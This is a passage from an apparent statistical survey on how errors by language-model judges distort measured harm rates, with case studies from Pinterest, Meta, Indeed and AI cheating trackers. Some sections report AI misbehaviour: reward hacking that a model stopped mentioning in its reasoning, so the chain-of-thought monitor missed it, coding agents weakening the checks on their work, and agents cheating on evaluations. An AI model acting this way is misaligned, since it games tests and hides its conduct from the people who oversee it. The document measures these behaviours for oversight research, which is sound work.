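*SARSteer* argues that its published harm rates are upper bounds on the true rates because almost all of its judge's errors are false alarms. That is correct for the responses in the audit, but an upper bound of 13.8% is not much use if the true rate is 0.1%. Even a judge that wrongly flagged none of 314 harmless responses could have a false positive rate of nearly 1%, about ten times a harm rate of 0.1%.

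Error rates from an audit may not apply to the study the audit was meant to support. In the MLCommons benchmark, the ensemble flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. A judge with a false positive rate of 37.9% and a higher sensitivity would flag at least 37.9% of responses, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the harm rate for plain requests at −59%. The ensemble can therefore have wrongly flagged at most about 11% of the safe responses to plain requests in the benchmark.

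The most likely explanation is that the two sets of responses differed. The human-labelled responses came from 15 underlying requests, 10 jailbreaks and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models. Jailbreaks tend to produce half-refusals and disguised text, which are harder to classify than a flat refusal. If this explanation is right, the ensemble probably makes more false alarms under jailbreaks than on plain requests, and some of the 7.57-point rise the benchmark reports is judge error. Three of the larger models had fewer flagged responses under jailbreaks than without them, and Maple and colleagues list the evaluator's behaviour as one possible cause.

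### Writing style and language

To test the effect of style, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. People labelled the rewritten versions again, and at least 99% of the labels stayed the same. The judges' labels changed more. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful responses missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard.

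All three also made fewer false alarms on stories, which matters more when harm is rare. WildGuard's false positive rate fell from 12% to 6%, while its Youden's J changed little, from 0.86 to 0.82. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, its flagged rate would fall from 12.1% to 6.1%, so a model that told more stories would appear twice as safe. The drop in false positives was only three responses out of 50, so its size is very uncertain. Llama Guard's false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

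Combining several judges reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), the best jury of judges was steadier than individual judges, but apologetic wording and the order of the answers still affected its choices.

Audits of judges in multiple languages mostly report agreement with people, so they show where a judge gets worse but not which kind of mistake increases. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges typically matched human labels more than 85% of the time, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports gaps of more than 5% between judge and human labels in six of ten languages. In English, the gap was largest for privacy.

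In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked 320 of the judge's labels in each of five Indic languages, and agreement was nearly perfect in four. In Telugu, they rejected 68 labels. In every case, the judge had recorded a refusal, but the reviewer thought the model had complied with the request. When the request is harmful, this mistake means the judge misses a harm. Four of the 16 prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 rejections. Each prompt appears 20 times, under different models and test conditions, so the 320 labels provide much less information about the judge's accuracy on new prompts than labels for 320 different prompts would.

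An evaluator can also check a judge for consistency without human labels, since translating a response should not change whether it is safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses in six languages. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Four of the six judges had an alpha of at least 0.75 for their safety verdicts on violence, crime and similar subjects, but none exceeded 0.58 on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

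One of those results shows that high agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. The judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages on regulated advice 98.7% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.09. These figures imply that its less common verdict made up under 1% of the total. When it gave that verdict in one language, it seldom gave it in another.

### Type of attack and the model being judged

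*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest set of human labels, covering 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack, counting plain harmful requests as one. A judge called StrongREJECT had already flagged every response in the set. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, so the judge's precision was 22%.

The study then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful for every combination of attack and model, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B, which gives J values of −0.10 and 0.16. The negative value for Llama means that the judge flagged harmless responses more often than harmful ones. As with the exam answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 described earlier, an evaluator could not safely calibrate the judge on one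 model and use it on the other.

The title overstates the result. These four judges do about as well as a coin flip on responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, has already flagged. That excludes most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to classify. So the test mainly measures whether a second judge can remove StrongREJECT's false alarms, and these four mostly could not. The test does not cover harms that StrongREJECT missed.

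False alarms also inflate the success rates of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and evaluators usually count a success if the judge flags any of them, so a single false alarm can turn a failure into a success. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate at first, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

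### Disagreement among reviewers

Reviewers also disagree with one another. Audits usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69. If each of them marked about 72% of the responses as harmful, they disagreed on roughly 12% of all responses, close to the 13% on which the judge disagreed with the human labels.

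Nine people labelled 40 responses for Maple and colleagues. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave real help, so they agreed more on the verdict than on the reasons for it. A single person labelled the rest of the 859 responses, so nobody measured disagreement on those.

Some of what audits count as judge error is this kind of disagreement. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five judges differed from that of three people about harm in 39 of 500 responses. The study attributes 24 of those cases to borderline severity, 10 to cultural context and only five to clear mistakes by the judges.

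Judges also disagree with people on clear cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) let two raters mark a response as ambiguous or partly harmful. After the raters settled their differences, they labeled only 132 of 240 responses clearly safe or clearly harmful. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which judges disagreed, so ambiguity is probably less common elsewhere. GPT-4o matched the human label on only 103 of the 132 clear cases, and Llama Guard on 102.

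### Whether there is a true harm rate

If 30% of qualified reviewers would call a response harmful, the evaluator has to choose a rule for combining their opinions before the response can be labeled harmful or harmless. An engineering simulation doesn't need such a rule, because it returns the same margin every time it runs on the same input, and that margin determines whether the input fails.

Suppose that, out of a million conversations, all reviewers would call the same 500 harmful, 30% of reviewers would call another 2,000 harmful, and none would object to the rest. The harm rate then depends on the rule for combining the reviewers' judgments.

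| Rule for calling a conversation harmful | Expected number | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most of a very large panel say so | 500 | 0.05% |
| At least two of three reviewers say so | 932 | 0.09% |
| A single reviewer says so | 1,100 | 0.11% |
| At least one of three reviewers says so | 1,814 | 0.18% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although the conversations and the reviewers' opinions are the same. Borderline cases make this much difference to the rate because they outnumber the clear ones, as they probably do wherever serious harm is rare.

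The corrections still recover the rate that the rule defines, provided the evaluator assigns reviewers at random and applies one rule throughout. But the rate does not belong to the model alone. Kaur (2026) makes this argument in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and lists the scoring rule, the method of eliciting harm and the sampling protocol among the things that determine the rate. Two companies' harm rates are therefore comparable only if they used the same rule and had similar reviewers and traffic.

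### When a model has trained against the judge

Developers also use judges in training, where a language model learns to produce more of the outputs that score well. A judge can therefore change the behaviour it is used to measure, unlike an engineer's surrogate for a bridge. A harmful output that the judge misses scores as well as a harmless one.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs in every 100,000, and the judge flags 900 of them with no false alarms. Training then removes 95% of the harmful outputs the judge can detect and none of the others, leaving 45 that it detects and 100 that it misses. The model is safer, with 145 harmful outputs instead of 1,000, but the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.31. An evaluator who still uses 0.90 will estimate 50 harmful outputs, about a third of the true number.

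Google accidentally observed something similar in a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A penalty for reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) had also affected the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Over the run, hacking-related terms in that reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

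The sensitivity of a monitor that reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions would have fallen from 0.888 to 0.636. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that indicate them, from 1,000 to 1,260, the number caught would have fallen from 888 to about 801, an apparent improvement of 10% even though the behaviour got worse. Correcting the new count with the old sensitivity gives about 902 shortcuts, still fewer than the original 1,000. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement.

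This is one small run, and suspicious features do not prove a shortcut. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such training can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional.

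The evaluator can restore validity, whatever the reason for the judge's mistakes, by labeling a new random sample from the trained model, but this takes more labels than before training. In the example of the 1,000 harmful outputs, an evaluator who knew the flagged rate exactly would have needed about 1,000 labels on unflagged outputs for a 10% relative error before training, compared with 9,900 random labels without a judge. After training, the figures are about 48,000 and 69,000. Most of the remaining harm is now among outputs the judge does not flag, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by less than a third instead of nine-tenths.

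Reviewers who make the new labels also have to catch what the judge missed. If they had looked for shortcuts by reading the Gemini model's reasoning, they would have missed the same unmentioned shortcuts as the monitor, and their labels would have confirmed its low count. They would have needed to examine the solutions, for instance by running the code on tests the model had never seen. For harmful advice, reviewers might need to check a dose or a legal claim instead of relying on a cautious tone.

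Developers must also keep these labels out of training. If they use the labels to improve the judge and then retrain the model against it, the labels describe only the earlier model, and the evaluator needs a new sample from the retrained one.

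## Harm rates measured in deployed systems

Pinterest has run a sampling correction every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its content policies. It uses risk scores to guide the sampling, a language model to label the sample, and weights to correct for the uneven selection. Dobi and colleagues report how well the sampling works and how the company handles the language model's mistakes.

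### Pinterest's daily sample

The chance of drawing a post is proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + floor)

where γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky posts. With γ = 0 the score has no effect, and Pinterest normally uses γ = 1. New posts that have no score yet get a stand-in such as the day's median, so they can enter the sample too. In production, using the score made posts labelled as violating 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in the samples for three policy areas.

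Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of which broke the rules. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to reach the same precision.

| γ | Interval width relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
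| 0 | 1.85 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 800 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 100 |

The effective sample size shows how uneven the weights are. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but a few very large weights largely determined each estimate, and the interval was wider than with no risk score.

Large weights can make the estimated rate noisy even at γ = 1. Suppose the average score, weighted by views, is 0.2, and the team labels 10,000 posts. A violating post with a score of 0.8 adds 0.0025 percentage points to the estimated rate. One with a score of 0.01 adds 0.2 points, which is twice a true rate of 0.1%. The simulation's floor of one in a million satisfies the coverage condition but hardly limits the weights. Capping them at 10 in this example would require a floor of about 0.02.

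Risk scores also go out of date. To simulate this, Dobi and colleagues made the score worse at separating violating posts from harmless ones and left the labels unchanged. In the worst case the interval became 63% wider, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. That interval was still about 12% narrower than the one obtained without the score (γ = 0). When Pinterest replaces its score model, it runs the old and new scores side by side, and so far the main difference has been a modest change in interval width.

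### The labeller's errors

All the simulated labels in those tests were correct. In production, a harmless post that the language model wrongly flags gets the same weight as a real violation with the same score, because the weight depends only on how the post entered the sample.

Dobi and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The measured rate converges to 0.09% + 0.0999%, or about 0.19%, however good the sampling is. If the true rate fell by a fifth, to 0.08%, the measured rate would fall by less than a tenth, to 0.172%. Pinterest's week-to-week comparisons can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in the measured rate, so with these error rates the true rate would have to change by about twice as much to be detected.

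Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. Just below the first threshold, false positives inflate the measured rate by at most about 11%, which seems tolerable.

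It is hard to tell whether the labeller's false positive rate is above or below the threshold. If the measured harm rate is 0.1%, the threshold is 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is lower, people would have to review about 30,000 harmless posts and find that the labeller had flagged none of them. Dobi and colleagues recognise this problem and base the size of their human-checked samples on how many harmless posts they need.

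Pinterest draws the posts for human checking from the same weighted sample, because the estimate is biased by the model's false positive rate per view, which can differ greatly from its rate per post. Suppose 1% of harmless posts collect half of all views, and the model wrongly flags 0.2% of those popular posts but only 0.01% of the others. Its false positive rate is then 0.012% counted by post but 0.105% counted by view, nearly nine times higher.

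The company withholds the labeller's error rates but has published how they differ from a single human reviewer's on expert-labelled test sets. In one policy area, the false positive rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the single reviewer's for a majority vote of three reviewers, and 0.6 points higher for a majority vote of three model labels. Since no rate can be negative, the single reviewer's must have been at least 1.3% and the model vote's at least 1.9%. On traffic with a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 1.9% would make the measured rate about 20 times too high. The labeller is probably far more accurate on everyday posts, which include fewer borderline cases than a test set, and experts had not yet reviewed the prompt behind these figures. But the published differences don't show whether its false positive rate in production is low enough to measure rare harms accurately.

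Replacing the language model can also change the measured rate. In another policy area, the sensitivities of individual models differed by up to 18 percentage points, so Pinterest tests every new version against expert labels before using it.

When the measured rate rises unusually, the team relabels the same posts and sends experts the flagged posts that most influence the estimate. This can catch false positives but not violations the model missed.

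### Scores instead of labels in A/B tests

Pinterest also runs A/B tests, which show different versions of the site to randomly chosen groups of users. Labelling a separate sample for every group on every day would take about a billion labels a year for each content category. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe a substitute that Pinterest has used since January 2026:

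1. Sort posts into buckets according to a model's score for the category.
2. Use the daily labelled sample to estimate what share of the views in each bucket belong to the category.
3. Count what share of each test group's views fall in each bucket.
4. Multiply the two shares for each bucket and add up the results.

The method needs no new labels and covers about 250 test groups a day. It assumes that a bucket's rate is the same in every group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for some comparisons. For example, an image filed under art may be more likely to be AI-generated than one filed under home decor with the same AI-generation score.

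The assumption is also doubtful when the change under test uses the same score. Suppose 1% of views are in the high-score bucket, where 10% are violations, and the rest are in the low-score bucket, where 0.05% are violations. The overall rate is about 0.15%. A new filter then removes half of the high-score views, and users instead see similar posts that fall in the low-score bucket. If 5% of these replacement views are violations, the overall rate falls by a sixth, but the method applies the usual 0.05% to them and reports a fall of a third.

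Xu and colleagues tested filters of this kind on two content categories and compared the score-based estimates with labels from each group.

| Category | Method | Without filter | With filter | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Language-model labels | 3.61% | 2.91% | 0.70 |
| First | Scores | 3.81% | 2.78% | 1.03 |
| Second | Language-model labels | 1.32% | 1.01% | 0.31 |
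| Second | Scores | 1.36% | 0.87% | 0.49 |

The scores overstated the two falls by 47% and 58%. Xu and colleagues write that all the score-based estimates lie within the 95% intervals from the labels, but the last, 0.87%, is below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Chance could account for either gap, though both are in the direction that replacing filtered posts would produce.

The method did better without such a filter. A test that only changed a menu icon showed no significant difference by either method. Across about 300 audits, the score-based 95% interval contained the labelled estimate 92% of the time. Sampling error in the labelled estimates accounts for part of the shortfall.

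Pinterest looks for small effects by comparing the groups every day and counting how often the difference has the same sign. In one test, the labels showed a fall from 3.83% to 3.67%, which was not statistically significant. The daily score-based comparisons showed a relative fall of 4.2% (p < 0.001). However, every comparison used the same bucket rates, so an error in those rates would have recurred each day. The consistent sign is therefore good evidence that the mix of scores changed, but weaker evidence that the true rate changed.

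Xu and colleagues treat the language model's labels as correct, so their audits do not test the model's labelling. The model's false positives bias an A/B test less than a daily total, because they add about the same amount to both groups and mostly cancel in the difference.

### Meta's prevalence figures

Large platforms measured harm rates before language models could do the labelling. In 2019 Facebook described a metric called prevalence, which counts views, like Pinterest's metric. Facebook estimates prevalence by labelling a sample of the content people saw.

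Changes in how human reviewers work have affected the published figures. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affect how reviewers label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives the same main explanation for rises in several categories on Facebook and Instagram in the previous quarter.

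The measured rate on Instagram therefore rose by about half, or 0.035 percentage points, without any evidence that users were seeing more nudity. Reviewers could cause such a rise by flagging 35 more harmless views in every 100,000, which would make the new figure less accurate than the old one, or by catching violations they had previously missed, which would make it more accurate.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the fall to language models it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Meta does not say in its overview whether AI also labelled the samples. If it did, the change in labelling could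 account for some of the fall. Meta could separate the two effects by having people and the AI label the same random sample.

Meta also publishes a precision figure, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines it as the share of content the company acted on that really broke the rules. It cannot be used to correct the prevalence figures, because that requires the error rates of the labels in the prevalence sample.

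### Flagged rates for AI systems

A full correction needs a flagged rate and both of the judge's error rates. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* gives all three, although the job site was measuring job matching rather than harm. It wanted to know how many poor job recommendations it could fix with information its system could already represent. A language model said yes for 56.4% of about 4,000 records. People checked about 100 of them, which gave a sensitivity of 0.735 and a false positive rate of 0.222. The Rogan–Gladen correction is then

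(0.564 − 0.222) / (0.735 − 0.222) = 0.667

or 66.6% in Indeed's unrounded calculation, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If the 100 or so records were a random sample, simply counting the human labels would have given an interval about half as wide. As in the Chatbot Arena experiments, the judge was too inaccurate for the correction to save labels.

A missing false positive rate leaves much more uncertainty when the harm is rare. OpenAI's figure of 0.056% for potential harassment, mentioned earlier, is a flagged rate. If sensitivity is 0.9, the true rate would be 0.062% with no false positives, 0.007% with a false positive rate of 0.05%, and zero with a false positive rate of 0.056%.

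A second dataset can sometimes put an upper bound on a judge's false positive rate. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language-model judge on real sessions with AI coding agents. One behaviour it looked for was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission. The judge found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce, Zhang's own organisation.

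A figure that rounds to 0.0% means at most one flagged session in 3,671, so the judge's false positive rate on those sessions was very probably below 0.13%. If the same limit holds for SWE-chat, nearly all of the 1.9% is real. The true rate then depends mainly on sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | True rate if false positive rate is 0 | True rate if false positive rate is 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
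| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.5% |

The assumption that the limit carries over is weak because the two collections involve different users and tasks, so a judge could make more false alarms on the public sessions. Zhang designed the judging rules especially to avoid false positives among severe cases, which supports the low limit but may also have reduced the judge's sensitivity.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language-model monitor to find attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The institute refined the monitor to reduce false positives, estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had found by hand, and describes the results as lower bounds. A flagged rate is a lower bound only if false positives are no more numerous than misses. The estimated miss rate may also be too low, since cheating that people can find by hand is probably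 easier for a monitor to find too. *SARSteer*, by contrast, presents its flagged rates as upper bounds.

NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every instance of successful cheating in its published figures and warned that its tool could have missed others. Unless reviewers made mistakes, these figures are lower bounds, because they count only true positives.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

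Some of the lowest published rates of agent misbehaviour come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8%, the highest, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

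The tracker's front page gives no error rate for the scoring. The next table shows how much scoring errors could matter, assuming the scoring method catches 90% of cheating and has the same false positive rate for every model.

| Model | Published rate | Corrected, no false positives | Corrected, 0.5% false positives | Corrected, 0.8% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0 |
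| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 69.8% | 69.6% | 69.5% |

A false positive rate of 0.8% would account for all of GPT-6.2 Astra's apparent cheating but would barely affect the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so no plausible scoring error would explain the large gap between the two models. Scoring error could still change the order of the best models. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, is at 1.1%, and it would rank below Astra even if both cheated equally often, provided the scoring wrongly flagged Sol 0.3 percentage points more often.

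Sampling error is also large. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, with five runs of each scenario variant. An average over 25 scenarios can also depend on very few of them. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. An honest agent would get the same score if the scoring wrongly counted a fifth of its runs on that one scenario as cheating.

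At such low rates, checking for false positives takes little work. If a model had 500 runs of equal weight, 0.8% would be four flagged runs, and a reviewer could read them all. Checking for missed cheating takes more work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 496 unflagged runs contained cheating, the reviewer would have to read about 220 of them, chosen at random, and find no cheating in any.
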